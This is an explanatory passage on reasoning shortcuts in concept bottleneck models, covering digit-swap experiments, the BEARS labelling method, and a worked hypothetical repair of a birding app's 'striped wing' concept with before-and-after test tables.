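Experiments confirm that this happens to real models. Marconato and colleagues trained models to add two handwritten digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, which allowed even and odd digits to exchange meanings. One model had an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits. Concept labels alone raised the digit score to only 21.5, perhaps because this model has an extra neural layer that can compensate for wrong digits. In another experiment, three types of model had concept scores of about 0 when they learned only to add a few pairs of digits, and between 98 and 100 when they had to add and multiply the same pairs.

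An ordinary CBM that has concept labels for every image can't simply swap two concepts. The risk of a swap returns when there are few labels, and it is greater because the model also learns the rule that turns concepts into a prediction. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) counted the shortcuts in the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd. They found 64 when the rule was fixed and about 100,000 when the model had to learn it.

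They also trained a CBM on pairs of digits that never had an even digit followed by an odd one, then tested it only on pairs that did. Its F1 score was 0.01 without concept labels and 0.40 with all of them. It reached 0.97 only when they also trained the label predictor directly on true concept values. So correct concepts are not enough if the label predictor has learned a rule that happens to fit the combinations in its training data.

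Labelling takes effort, so it matters which examples are labelled. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes a method that trains several concept predictors and asks for labels where the concepts are most uncertain. In the driving example, a correct predictor and a swapped one disagree only about photographs with a pedestrian or a red light but not both, so those are the ones worth labelling. On artificial images of simple shapes, 50 labels chosen this way raised concept accuracy to more than 90%, while accuracy levelled off at around 75% with other ways of choosing. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes finding a remedy that works without much labelling as still an open problem.

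### Repairing a wing-pattern score

In a hypothetical example, a birding app uses a CBM trained on class-level labels. A user photographs a sparrow with a striped head and plain wings. The app scores "striped wing" at 0.88, predicts the wrong species and gives striped wings as a reason. When the user sets the score to 0, the prediction becomes correct.

One mistake could be an accident, so the developers search their records. Users have corrected "striped wing" 50 times. They lowered the score in 41 of those cases, and in 36 of the 41 the bird had a striped head. The developers set these 36 photographs aside for testing.

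Next, two birders relabel 200 training photographs without knowing the species labels. They agree on 94% of the photographs in which the wing is visible, so the definition is good enough. But many training photographs in which the wing is hidden are also labelled "striped". The developers then blur parts of the bird. Blurring the wing lowers the score by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.04 for an equal area of the back and 0.60 for the head. The model has learned to use the head as a stand-in for the wing, like the models in the audit by Saralajew and colleagues. Training on the labels for hidden wings encouraged this. Wing pattern is a proper clue to the species, so the concept should stay.

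The developers have each photograph relabelled separately and leave hidden wings out of the training objective for this concept. Then they count what is left:

| Head | Wing | Training photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | Striped | 900 |
| Striped | Plain | 40 |
| Plain | Striped | 60 |
| Plain | Plain | 2,000 |

Even with perfect labels, a model that predicts the wing concept from the head would be right about 2,900 of 3,000 photographs, or 97%, so relabelling alone would do little to discourage this shortcut. The developers therefore collect several hundred more photographs in which head and wing differ, and mark the wing region in some of them for use in training. They retrain the concept predictor on concept labels alone, so that the species labels can't make the score depend on the head again. They then refit the label predictor to the new scores.

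For the test they use new photographs, with equal numbers of each combination of head and wing.

| Head | Wing | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | Striped | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Striped | Plain | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Plain | Striped | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Plain | Plain | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Before the repair, a striped head raised the score by more than 0.7 whatever the wing looked like, and a striped wing raised it by about 0.1. Now a striped wing raises it by 0.76 and a striped head by 0.07. Similarly, blurring the wing lowers the score by 0.58, while blurring the head lowers it by 0.04. The developers repeat the blurring test for "striped back" and the other pattern concepts, in case one of them has started to respond to the head instead. Finally, they test the 36 photographs from the users' records. The "striped wing" score is now below 0.5 for 34 of them, and in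 the other two the wing is in deep shadow.
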